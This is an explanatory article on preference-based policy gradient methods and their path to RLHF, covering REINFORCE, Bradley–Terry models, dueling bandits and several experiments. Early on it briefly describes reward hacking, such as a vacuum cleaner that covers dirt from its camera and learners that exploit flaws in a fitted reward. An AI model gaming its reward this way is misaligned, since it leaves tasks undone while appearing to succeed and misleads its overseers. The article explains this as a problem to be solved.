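# Preference-Based Policy Gradient Methods and How They Led to Learning from Human Feedback

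## The task and its two ingredients: policy gradients and pairwise comparisons

Preference-based policy gradient methods train a system when the only feedback is which of two behaviours somebody prefers. They belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries things out and adjusts itself according to how well they went. Ordinarily, a programmer writes a formula that scores the program's behaviour with a number called the reward. In preference-based methods, a person instead compares two attempts and picks the better one, and an algorithm uses many such judgements to adjust the system's parameters. The name covers any method that moves those parameters along a gradient estimated from comparisons, whether it uses the comparisons directly or first fits a reward to them. Researchers working on search engines and robots developed most of the parts between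 2009 and 2016. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind used them to train deep neural networks, and researchers later used the same procedure to train language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Easy to judge, hard to score

Anyone who has seen a backflip can watch two short clips of a simulated robot attempting one and tell which came closer. Writing a formula to score the attempts is much harder. It would have to turn joint angles, heights and speeds into a number at every moment, and the obvious candidates fail quickly. A reward for backward rotation, for instance, would be just as high for rolling along the floor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead taught a robot to backflip from comparisons, using around 900 pieces of feedback by DeepMind's (2017) count. They had in mind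 tasks in which a person can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Given a demonstration, an algorithm could copy it, or could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what reward the demonstrator seemed to be pursuing. Demonstrations are hard to get for this task because few people can do a backflip, and nobody can do one in a body with a robot's joints.

Even when someone can write a reward, it tends to cause problems. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) sorts these into four types. One is reward hacking, where the learner collects the reward without doing the task. For example, a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when no dirt is left, but detects dirt only by camera, may cover the dirt up. Another is reward shaping, which is difficult because the reward must both define the goal and guide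 the learner toward it. A reward given only for a finished backflip defines the goal exactly but gives a beginner no guidance, because every early attempt scores zero. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, and then have to keep the learner from pursuing those rewards instead of the goal.

Infinite rewards come up where some event must never happen. In a cancer-treatment problem, the patient's death ought to count as infinitely bad, but the standard algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite one. The remaining problem is the trade-off between objectives. Combining several objectives into one reward requires exchange rates, such as how much jerkiness to accept for a little more speed. Perhaps nobody knows these rates beforehand, so even with a numeric reward, the designer ends up training under several weightings and comparing the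 resulting behaviours.

The 2017 work also had a safety motive. In its announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI warned that using a simple proxy for a complex goal, or getting the goal slightly wrong, can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behaviour.

Comparisons help with some of the four problems more than others. A judge can prefer half a rotation to none, which reduces the need for reward shaping, and can settle trade-offs case by case without writing down an exchange rate. A judge can also rank a patient's death below everything else without giving it a number. Comparisons help least with reward hacking. A vacuum cleaner that hides dirt from its camera may also hide it from a person watching the footage, and a reward fitted to comparisons can have weaknesses of its own. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training to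 stop the learner from exploiting such weaknesses.

### What a policy gradient is

The thing to improve is a policy: a rule, with adjustable parameters θ, that gives the probability π(a | s; θ) of each action a in each state s. For the robot, a state might be the positions and speeds of its joints, an action a set of forces at the joints, and θ the weights of a neural network. Running the policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to the end. Its probability is a product of three kinds of factor:

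P(τ; θ) = μ(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) × δ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here μ is the distribution of starting states and δ gives the probability of the next state, which for the robot comes from the simulated physics. The product runs over all time steps t.

Suppose for now that rewards exist. The return R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. (Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which changes nothing important below.) A good policy is one with a high expected return:

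J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) R(τ), summed over all trajectories τ

The policy gradient, ∇J, is the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. We can't compute it by summing over all trajectories, and for a physical robot we may not know δ. Four steps avoid these problems.

1. Differentiate. The return of a given trajectory doesn't depend on θ, only the chance of producing that trajectory does, so ∇J = Σ ∇P(τ; θ) R(τ).
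2. Rewrite the derivative. Since the derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, ∇P = P ∇log P. Substituting gives ∇J = Σ P(τ; θ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ). That is now an average over trajectories weighted by how often the policy produces them, and running the policy gives samples from exactly that distribution.
3. Take the logarithm of the product. It becomes a sum, and only the π terms contain θ. The starting distribution and the physics drop out: ∇log P(τ; θ) = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ).
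4. Estimate the average. Run the policy N times and compute the mean of R(τ) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) over the N trajectories.

The result is the REINFORCE estimator. For each trajectory, it computes the parameter change that would make the trajectory's actions more likely and scales that change by the return. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average, and it requires no model of the environment.

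Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the rule for networks of randomly firing units, and his proof works unit by unit rather than over whole trajectories. The name REINFORCE abbreviates his update, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus some reference value, and the characteristic eligibility is the ∇log π term. Williams also gave an episodic version with a single reward at the end of a run of many steps. He reported that it was especially slow and found this unsurprising, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that happened in the run. The same issue matters for comparisons, where a single judgement also tends to cover a whole stretch of behaviour.

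### One update by hand

The smallest possible policy has one state and two actions, A and B. A single number z, the logit, determines the probability of A through the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With z = 0, both actions have probability 0.5. Suppose the policy samples A and receives a reward of 1, and the step size is 0.1. The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, which is 0.5 here, so the logit increases by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability of A is now 1 / (1 + e^(−0.05)), about 0.512. Because the update is proportional to the reward, a reward of 10 would have raised the logit to 0.5 and the probability to about 0.62.

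Now suppose both actions earn a reward, 2 for A and 1 for B. If the policy samples B first, the logit moves by 0.1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.05, towards the worse action, because B's reward is positive. Sampling A moves it by +0.10. The average update, +0.025, favours A, but each time the policy samples B, it becomes more likely to sample B again. Williams notes that when rewards are always positive, this kind of learner drifts like a biased random walk and has some chance of settling permanently on the inferior action.

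The remedy is to subtract a reference value, the baseline, from the reward. With a baseline of 1.5, sampling A moves the logit by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.025, and sampling B moves it by 0.1 × (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.025. The average step is the same as before, but it no longer varies with the action sampled. In real problems, some noise remains. A baseline leaves the average unchanged because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so their derivatives sum to zero, and multiplying them by a constant still gives a sum of zero. The baseline can be any value that doesn't depend on the action just sampled. Williams's theory offered no way to choose among baselines, but extensive experiments had convinced him that one that tracks recent rewards could greatly speed up learning.

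Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, put this on a broader footing with the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s; θ) Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and d(s) is a weight for how often the policy visits s. The gradient doesn't include the derivative of d(s), even though changing θ also changes which states the policy reaches, so an algorithm can estimate the gradient from the states it happens to visit. Replacing Q with the observed return recovers REINFORCE. Replacing it with a learned estimate gives an actor-critic method, in which one function chooses actions and another evaluates them. Sutton and colleagues proved that such a method can converge to a locally optimal policy if the two functions meet certain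 compatibility conditions. No small change of parameters improves a locally optimal policy, but it may be far from the best.

Under the theorem, any function of the state can serve as a baseline without biasing the gradient. Sutton and colleagues recommend the best available estimate of V(s), the policy's average return from that state. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Their convergence argument requires only the relative values of the actions within a state, not their absolute level. This is encouraging for learning from comparisons, which provide information only about relative quality.

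### From comparisons to scores

A comparison, or preference, is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better, with no number attached. People could instead be asked for a rating. Wirth and colleagues accept that a graded answer contains more information than a binary one, but doubt whether an expert can convey the extra information reliably. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people wanted.

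People also make mistakes and change their minds, so the usual approach treats a comparison as a chance event. Give every trajectory a hidden score u. The probability that trajectory 1 beats trajectory 2 then depends on the difference u₁ − u₂, and the function that turns the difference into a probability is the link function. The most common choice is the logistic function from the worked example, which gives the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

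P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u₁ − u₂)))

Equal scores give each trajectory a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring trajectory a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Some methods in the survey by Wirth and colleagues use the cumulative normal curve as the link instead. It has a similar shape in the middle but approaches 0% and 100% faster at the ends, so a single win by a much lower-scoring trajectory counts more heavily against the scores.

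Adding 5 to every score changes none of the model's predictions, so comparisons can't reveal the absolute level of the scores. This is mostly harmless for a policy gradient, because a baseline absorbs any constant added to every return. Infinite rewards also reappear, because if a person never prefers a trajectory in which the patient dies, the best-fitting gap between that trajectory and the others is infinite, and something outside the data has to limit it.

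There are also judgements that scores can at best approximate. A person may usually prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, or may find two behaviours incomparable because each is better by a different standard. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, adds that reinforcement learning assumes a given state and action always return the same reward, while human preferences drift with experience. They may drift even during a long labelling session.

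### One bit in place of a number

Pairwise comparisons can't be used directly in the REINFORCE formula, which needs a number R(τ) for each trajectory. A comparison provides at most one bit of information, about which of two trajectories a person prefers. If the person prefers the left-hand backflip to the right-hand one, the left-hand one might deserve a return of 1 or of 10. In the two-action example, those returns led to probabilities of 0.512 and 0.62. Both backflips might also be worse than the policy's average, and then a correct update would make both less likely.

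Scoring the winner 1 and the loser 0 gives the formula a number, but a trajectory's return then depends on what it is compared with. The same attempt earns 1 against a clumsy rival and 0 against a graceful one. Somebody would also have to judge every trajectory. Christiano and colleagues reject using human feedback directly as a reward because it would be too expensive for their systems, which required hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

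Wirth and colleagues find three ways in the literature to use preferences: learn a policy directly, learn a preference relation, or learn a utility function.

Learning a policy directly means searching for parameters whose behaviour agrees with the judgements, without first modelling what the person likes. One version in the survey, from Busa-Fekete and colleagues in 2013 and 2014, runs two policies, shows an expert pairs of their trajectories, and uses one policy's share of wins to estimate the probability that it is better. This requires no assumptions about scores, but it takes a great many comparisons because those made for one pair of policies cannot be reused for the next. An earlier version, from Wilson and colleagues in 2012, reuses old comparisons by checking whether a candidate policy's trajectories are closer to the preferred trajectory than to the rejected one. That requires a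 sensible measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define when states have many dimensions.

Learning a preference relation means training a model to predict, for a given state, which of two actions the person would favour. Fürnkranz and colleagues did this in 2012 with a classifier for each pair of actions. In every state the classifiers vote, and the policy takes the action with the most votes. This method uses neither returns nor a policy gradient. The resulting policy also shares a weakness that Sutton and colleagues had pointed out in methods that always take the action with the highest estimated value. An arbitrarily small change in an estimate can switch the chosen action, whereas a small step along a policy gradient changes the action probabilities only a little.

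The term "action preference" has two meanings. Wirth and colleagues use it for a human judgement that, in state s, one action is better than another. Reinforcement learning textbooks use it for the numerical scores inside a policy. A common kind of policy, which Sutton and colleagues use as an example, computes a score for every action, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. The logit z above was effectively such a score, and it rose from 0 to 0.05 without any human judgement. With two actions, the policy's formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula, but in the policy it gives the probability that the system takes action A, while in the Bradley–Terry model it gives the probability that a person favours trajectory 1.

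Learning a utility function, the approach that led to RLHF, means fitting the hidden scores themselves. "Utility function" is the older term for a reward model. Often the fitted utility of a trajectory is a sum of utilities for its individual steps, U(τ) = Σₜ U(sₜ, aₜ), which has the same form as a return. It can then replace R(τ) in the formula, and any ordinary policy gradient method can use it. It can also score trajectories that no one has seen, which answers the objection about cost.

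The learned utility function adds a second source of error. Summing utility over steps presupposes that the person's judgement breaks down that way, which is false if the person notices things missing from the recorded state. Wirth and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. A utility function can agree with every recorded comparison while the policy trained on it fails to produce the preferred behaviour, because the policy is constrained by the dynamics of the environment and the utility function is not. They write that the relationship between the utility function's error and the policy's error is unclear in general, and the methods rely on the assumption that a higher expected utility will bring more of the trajectories people prefer.

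## Choosing what the person compares

The designer of a system that learns from comparisons must choose whether a person compares two actions in the same state, two states, or two whole trajectories. The algorithm then has to work out any links between actions and their eventual consequences that the person's judgment doesn't supply.

### Actions, states and trajectories

*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, uses annotated chess games as an example of feedback that compares both actions and states. Annotators mark moves on a scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. In one game, the notes mark Black's queen move "?" and two alternatives, a pawn move "?!" (dubious) and a knight capture "??", which ranks three actions in the same state. Annotators also rank states by marking positions on a scale from a decisive advantage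 for White to a decisive advantage for Black.

To compare actions usefully, the judge has to know their long-term consequences. In chess, a capture may win a pawn now but lose the game ten moves later. Wirth and colleagues call action comparisons demanding for this reason. If the judge reports only which action looks better at the moment, the algorithm can't do much with the answer, because it applies to one state and doesn't show how a gain there weighs against a loss elsewhere. If the judge does consider the long run, the algorithm can take the preferred action in every judged state and only has to learn what to do in the others.

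State comparisons demand slightly less of the judge, who needn't weigh particular moves but still has to estimate what a position will lead to. They also relate different parts of the state space to each other, which action comparisons don't. But to use them to choose actions, the algorithm needs a model of the environment that predicts which state each action leads to. State comparisons also can't replace action comparisons. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that a very good move may only save a player from immediate defeat and leave a poor position, while a bad move may miss a checkmate and still leave a good one.

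With trajectories, the judge has nothing to predict, because the consequences are there to see. One robot arm reached its target smoothly and the other jerked its way there. The price is that a single judgement now covers hundreds of actions, and the algorithm has to work out which of them deserve the credit. In an earlier, preliminary survey, also called *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Wirth and Fürnkranz note that a preference between two trajectories doesn't carry over to their parts. The winner may have had the worse first half and made up for it later. (Most later methods handle credit by fitting a utility to each step.)

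Formally, action and state comparisons can both be expressed as trajectory comparisons. Comparing two actions in the same state is comparing two one-step trajectories that start there. Preferring one state to another means preferring the best action in the first state to every action in the second, which is a set of one-step trajectory comparisons.

### Ranking actions by simulating what follows

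A chess expert can supply the foresight that action comparisons require. Where there is no such expert, a simulator may be able to supply it. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), and the 2012 paper by Fürnkranz and colleagues is an extended version of that work. Let π be the current policy and τ(a) the trajectory that results from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The trajectory is random, since the environment may be. Action a counts as better than action b in state s if

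P(τ(a) beats τ(b)) > P(τ(b) beats τ(a))

A judge therefore doesn't need to know what perfect play would look like, only to compare trajectories that the current policy actually produces. The algorithm runs in rounds:

1. Sample a set of states.
2. In each state, try every action. Set the simulator to that state, take the action, then follow the current policy to the end or to a step limit. Repeat this several times.
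3. For each pair of actions, compare the outcomes. If a statistical test shows that one action is better, record the pair as a training example.
4. Train the ranking model, whose pairwise classifiers vote on the actions in any given state.
5. Let the new policy take the top-ranked action in every state, discard the old examples, and start again. Stop when the policy no longer improves or after a fixed number of rounds.

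This procedure modifies a method that Lagoudakis and Parr published in 2003. Their method also simulated every action, but it recorded an example only if one action was significantly better than all the others. If two actions tied for best, it recorded no example for that state, even if both were far better than the rest.

The first case study measured this waste on two standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. A policy succeeded if it balanced the pole for more than 1,000 steps or got the car out in fewer than 75. Fürnkranz and colleagues ran each problem with 3, 5, 9 and 17 available actions, which divided the same push into finer and finer steps. They tried 75 parameter settings, ten times each. They compared the older method, the new one, and a hybrid that trained the ranking model only on pairs containing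 the best action.

With more actions to choose from, the older method and the hybrid reached lower success rates, while the new method's best rate stayed about the same. Since the hybrid used the same ranking model as the new method, the new method's advantage must have come from the comparisons between inferior actions. On the pole problem, when the number of actions rose from three to nine, the share of sampled states that gave the older method a training example fell from 59% to 27%, while the new method's share rose from 74% to 78%. On the car problem, the older method's share fell from 32% to 15% and the new method's rose from 45% to 54%.

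These problems have ordinary numerical rewards, which the older method needs in order to run, and the program derived its comparisons from those rewards. The second case study used no numerical reward. It used a published simulation of chemotherapy in which a policy chooses one of four doses each month for six months. At the maximum dose, the drug reduces the tumour's size by 0.6 each month and adds 0.6 to a toxicity score, on scales where patients start between 0 and 2. A larger tumour also raises toxicity, higher toxicity makes the tumour grow, and both increase the chance of death. The simulation's designers had trained a policy with a numerical reward that required four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a death.

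Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced all of that with a rule for comparing two treatments. If the patient survives only one treatment, that treatment wins. If the patient dies under both, the treatments are incomparable. If the patient survives both, one treatment wins only if it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. Otherwise, the two are incomparable. For each pair of doses in a state, the algorithm ran ten pairs of simulated treatments and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often.

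Fürnkranz and colleagues trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients, then tested it on 200 new ones against four fixed doses and a random choice of dose. A clinic could also mix two fixed doses by giving one to some patients and the other to the rest. No such mixture matched the learned policy on both toxicity and tumour size, although a mixture could beat random dosing. They also report a significantly lower death rate under the learned policy than under the others. So an algorithm can learn a sensible policy from comparisons even when many pairs are incomparable and nobody has specified how much toxicity is acceptable for a given reduction in tumour size.

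In both studies, a program, not a person, computed every comparison from simulated outcomes, and it would be hard to make as many by hand. Four doses make six pairs, and each sampled state used 60 comparisons. If each of the 1,000 patients contributed just one state, a single round would take 60,000 comparisons. Wirth and Fürnkranz explain that the method needs so many because each preference updates only one pair of actions in one state.

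A variant that compared only two random actions per state learned about as much from each recorded preference but needed more simulation. The extra simulation would be worthwhile if a person were judging, since it usually costs less than a person's time, but the variant doesn't reduce the number of judgements.

Another problem is that the algorithm needs a simulator it can start from any state it samples, which Fürnkranz and colleagues call "a strong prerequisite". Nobody can return a physical robot to mid-air with every joint moving at the same speed as before, or put one patient through the same six months twice. Fürnkranz and colleagues also left open the theoretical question of under what conditions local preferences between actions are enough to recover a policy that is best overall.

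### Inferring the policy the judge has in mind

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), had the judge compare trajectories directly. They assumed that the judge has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory looks more like what that policy would do. The algorithm then has to infer that policy.

It keeps a probability distribution over the policy's parameters θ. At the start, this is a bell curve that favours small values. Each query shows the judge two short trajectories from the same starting state. To learn from the answer, the algorithm needs to know how probable that answer would be if a particular θ were the target. Let d(τ, θ) be the average distance between trajectory τ and the trajectories that policy θ produces from the same start. Then

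P(1 beats 2 | θ) = Φ((d(τ₂, θ) − d(τ₁, θ)) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ sets how often the judge errs. If policy θ behaves much more like trajectory 1, a win for trajectory 1 is nearly certain. By Bayes' rule, the algorithm multiplies the starting distribution by this probability for every answer so far. Parameters whose behaviour resembles the preferred trajectories gain weight and the rest lose it. No formula gives the resulting distribution, so the algorithm draws samples from it and, at the end, returns the most probable policy it has drawn.

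Answering queries takes people time, so Wilson and colleagues also worked on choosing good ones. Their first method, query by disagreement, draws two policies from the current distribution, runs both from a sampled starting state, and shows the judge the resulting trajectories only if they differ enough. Their second, expected belief change, generates a batch of candidate queries and computes how far each possible answer would shift the distribution. It weights those shifts by how likely the answers are and picks the query with the largest expected shift. This takes about ten times as much computation as query by disagreement.

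They tested the method on four simulated tasks: swinging a two-link robot up into a handstand, getting the underpowered car up its hill, balancing a pole on a cart, and keeping a bicycle upright. The policies had between 12 and 100 parameters. Trajectories were ten steps long for the robot and the car, and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, for the bicycle. The algorithm learned the target policy on all four tasks, even with randomly chosen queries.

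Choosing queries carefully helped more on some tasks than on others. On the car task, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change, because random policies often produced nearly identical trajectories and comparing them gave little information. Careful selection also helped a lot on the pole task. On the handstand task, 25 random queries were already enough, so there was little to gain. Selection also made little difference on the bicycle task, where Wilson and colleagues used only nearly balanced starting states because from most others the bicycle falls whatever the rider does.

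These numbers are far more realistic for a human judge than 60,000, but the judge was again a program. It had a hand-designed target policy and answered by computing the distances in the formula above, with some random error. The learner's model of the judge was therefore exactly right, which it wouldn't be for a person. The experiments show that the inference and query selection work when the model is right, but they don't test whether people judge by distance.

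People probably don't judge trajectories by the distance that Wilson and colleagues use, which compares two trajectories step by step and adds up the differences in state and action. Suppose the target is a small hop, and the robot's height over four steps is 0, 1, 0, 0. A perfect hop that comes one step late has heights 0, 0, 1, 0. If we count only height, the late hop differs from the target by 1 at two steps, for a distance of 2. A robot that never leaves the ground differs by 1 at only one step, for a distance of 1. The formula therefore ranks the robot that stayed on the ground above the one that hopped late, while most people would pick the late hop. The model allows a designer to use a better distance function, but the designer would then have to write a formula for good behaviour, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

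### Why trajectories became the usual choice

In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues found that trajectory comparisons were the most widely used kind. They explain that designers usually want to keep the expert's task simple. Human attention is scarce, and someone who could never say which joint torque is best at a given instant can still tell a smooth movement from a jerky one. Assigning credit to individual steps is also hard, but designers can improve that computation without asking more of the expert. Even the action-ranking method compares trajectories to find out which action is better.

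Preferences between trajectories are harder to interpret when the trajectories start in different states. If one walking robot starts upright and the other flat on its back, the first will probably look better even if its policy is worse, and the algorithm has no way to separate the effect of the policy from that of the starting state. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could deal with this. Both methods above avoid the problem by starting the trajectories from the same state, which is another reason they need a simulator that can start from any state.

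Neither method follows a policy gradient. Wilson and colleagues' method is closer to one, because its sampler uses gradients to find probable parameters, and the gradient of d contains the same sum of ∇log π terms as REINFORCE, with distance in place of return. But the sampler uses this gradient to search for the policy that best explains the answers, not to increase expected return.

The action-ranking work provided evidence that comparisons between mediocre options are useful and that a learner doesn't need a single numerical scale. Wilson and colleagues contributed the use of short excerpts, which a person can judge quickly, and the practice of asking about cases where plausible candidate policies disagree. Christiano and colleagues used versions of both ideas in 2017. However, neither the action-ranking work nor that of Wilson and colleagues had a way to use a judgement to adjust the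 policy's parameters slightly towards behaviour that people prefer.

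## Perturbing the policy's parameters and keeping changes that win

The most direct way to use people's judgements to make small adjustments to a policy is to change its parameters slightly at random, find out whether people prefer the result, and move the parameters towards the change if they do. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) applied this idea to search engines with an algorithm called Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent (DBGD). In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner compares two options at a time and sees only which one won.

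For a search engine, the policy is a retrieval function, or ranker, which scores each document for a query and sorts the documents by score. The state is the query with its candidate documents, the action is the ranking, and every trajectory is one step long. The parameters are weights w, one for each feature of a document, such as how often it contains the query's words.

### Turning clicks into comparisons

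Counting clicks on a ranking doesn't show how good it is, because people tend to click on results near the top even when they aren't relevant. A search engine could show each of two rankings to half its users, but detecting a small difference would then take a great many users. Interleaving merges the two rankings into a single list, so the same person judges both at once.

In *Multileave Gradient Descent for Fast Online Learning to Rank*, Schuth, Whiteson and colleagues compare one version, team-draft interleaving, to picking teams for a friendly match. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranker picks first, and each ranker adds its highest-placed remaining document. Suppose ranker A orders the documents a, b, c, d and ranker B orders them b, e, a, f. A wins the first toss and picks a, then B picks b. B wins the second toss and picks e, then A picks c because b is already taken. The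 user sees a, b, e, c. If she clicks on b and e, B wins by two clicks to none. Because of the coin tosses, neither ranker gets the better positions more often. According to Schuth and colleagues, interleaving typically needs ten to a hundred times less data than splitting users into two groups.

### The algorithm and why it climbs

DBGD starts from some weights w and uses two step sizes, an exploration step δ and an update step γ. For each query, it does the following:

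1. Draw a direction u at random, uniformly from all vectors of length 1.
2. Form a rival w′ = w + δu. If the rival lies outside the region of allowed weights, move it to the nearest point inside.
3. Interleave the rankings from w and w′, show the list to the user, and see which ranker wins.
4. If w′ wins, replace w with w + γu, again moving it back inside if necessary. Otherwise, leave w alone.

The update step γ can be much smaller than the exploration step δ. A large δ makes the two rankers different enough to tell apart, and a small γ limits how much the policy changes when the worse ranker wins by chance.

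Nothing in this procedure computes a gradient, but the average step follows one. Let f(w′) be the probability that w′ beats the current w. Since a loss contributes no movement, the average step is γ times the average of f(w + δu)u over all directions. For a small δ,

f(w + δu) ≈ f(w) + δ ∇f(w)·u

Multiply this by u and average. The f(w) part vanishes, because u and −u are equally likely. In the other part, the squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the products of different coordinates average zero. This leaves

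average step ≈ (γδ/d) ∇f(w)

Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan had published an exact version in 2005. It holds for any δ if f̂ replaces f on the right-hand side, where f̂(w) is the average of f over a ball of radius δ around w. Their estimate is called a one-point estimate because it uses the function's value at a single point. Yue and Joachims applied it to the probability of winning. They couldn't observe that probability, but a score of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss equals it on average.

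Yue and Joachims assume that each weight vector w has a hidden quality v(w), and that w′ beats w with probability f(w′) = σ(v(w′) − v(w)), where σ is a link function. At the current weights w, the gradient of f is σ′(0)∇v(w). Since σ′(0) is positive (1/4 for the logistic link), the direction that raises the chance of winning fastest also raises quality fastest.

For an example with one weight, let v(w) = −w², so that the best weight is 0. Start at w = 2 with δ = 0.5, γ = 0.1 and a logistic link. Half the time the algorithm tries 1.5, whose quality is −2.25 against −4 for the current weight, and this gap of 1.75 gives the rival an 85% chance of winning. The other half, it tries 2.5, whose quality is −6.25, and the rival has only a 10% chance. The average step is

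0.5 × 0.85 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.10 × (+0.1) ≈ −0.038

which is towards zero. The small-δ formula gives −0.05, a little too much, because it ignores the flattening of the logistic curve at large gaps.

REINFORCE varies the actions and uses ∇log π to compute how the parameters should change. DBGD doesn't need this gradient because it varies the parameters themselves. It therefore suits a ranker that sorts by score, since a sorted list doesn't change smoothly with the weights and has no useful derivative.

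### What the theory guarantees

A search engine learns while people are using it, so Yue and Joachims measure its regret. For each comparison, they take the share of users who would prefer the best possible ranker to w, minus one half, and the same for w′. They add these up over T comparisons and prove that the expected total is at most

2λ T^(3/4) √(26RdL)

R is the radius of a ball that contains all the allowed weights, L limits how fast the probability of winning can change with the weights, and λ is a factor that falls towards 1 as T grows.

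The exponent 3/4 comes from a trade-off in choosing the exploration step δ. A small δ makes the gradient estimates noisy, which adds regret proportional to √T/δ. Increasing δ shows users worse results and widens the gap between the smoothed f̂ and f, which adds regret proportional to δT. The best compromise is to shrink δ as T^(−1/4), which makes both terms grow as T^(3/4). Average regret per comparison therefore falls only as T^(−1/4), so halving its guaranteed level takes 16 times as many comparisons. If R and L stay the same, doubling the number of weights quadruples the comparisons needed for the same guarantee.

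The proof requires v to be smooth and strictly concave, so that it has only one peak. It also requires that the allowed region is convex, that the outcomes of different comparisons are independent, and that the link function is symmetric and steepest at zero. The step sizes in the bound depend on T and L, and a designer rarely knows L.

### Tests on synthetic functions and simulated search

Yue and Joachims first tested the method on five artificial quality functions of 50 weights. On their scale, a randomly chosen ranker has an average regret of about 1. With the exploration step δ near its theoretical value, average regret ranged from 0.33 on the easiest function to 0.76 on the hardest. On the easiest, multiplying δ by 0.6 raised regret to 0.50, and tripling it raised regret to 0.42. Tripling δ had a larger effect on another function, raising regret from 0.67 to 0.89, not much better than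 a randomly chosen ranker.

They also ran Flaxman and colleagues' method, which received the actual probability of winning, while DBGD received only a single win or loss. The two methods performed similarly on the plotted problems, so reducing the feedback to one bit apparently did little harm.

The more realistic test used Microsoft data with 1,000 training queries, about 50 documents per query, and 367 features per document. Yue and Joachims scored rankings by NDCG@10, a standard measure that gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top of the first ten results and equals 1 for the best possible order. Simulated users preferred one ranking to another with a probability given by the logistic function of ten times the difference in NDCG@10, so a difference of 0.02 gave the better ranking a 55% chance of being preferred.

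After ten million comparisons, the best setting (δ = 1, γ = 0.01) reached an NDCG of 0.595 on the training queries. The final score was at least 0.557 for every setting tested, with δ between 0.5 and 3 and γ between 0.001 and 0.1. A standard supervised method that learned from relevance labels for individual documents reached 0.612. Updating after every hundred comparisons instead of after each one made almost no difference, so a search engine could collect clicks during the day and update its ranker at night.

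The search task violated several of the theory's assumptions. NDCG changes abruptly when two documents swap places, and it has local maxima. DBGD still worked, at least when all users judged by the same measure.

### The cost of choosing directions at random

A search engine may be able to collect ten million comparisons, but a person watching a robot cannot. DBGD needs so many mainly because most random directions are nearly at right angles to the gradient. If we choose coordinates so that the gradient lies along one axis, the cosine of the angle between u and the gradient is u's coordinate on that axis, whose square averages 1/d. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore 1/√d, about 0.14 for 50 weights and 0.05 for 367.

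With 367 weights, a typical perturbation changes quality by about a twentieth as much as an equal step along the gradient. If the step along the gradient would win 73% of the time, a typical helpful perturbation would win 51% of the time. Even when it wins, nearly all of the movement is perpendicular to the gradient. The algorithm then discards the comparison and tries a new direction in the next query.

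Schuth and colleagues tackled this in 2016 by testing many directions at once. Multileaving extends the team draft to several rankers, so that one user's clicks compare the current ranker with, say, 20 rivals. If the current ranker isn't among the winners, the weights move towards a random winner or towards the average of all the winners. When simulated users often clicked on irrelevant results, DBGD reached an NDCG of 0.46 on a set of homepage searches after 1,000 queries, while multileaving with 20 rivals and averaging reached 0.75. When users clicked perfectly, the scores were 0.77 and 0.78, so most of the benefit came from averaging out noise. After 100,000 queries with the noisy users, the two methods performed about equally well.

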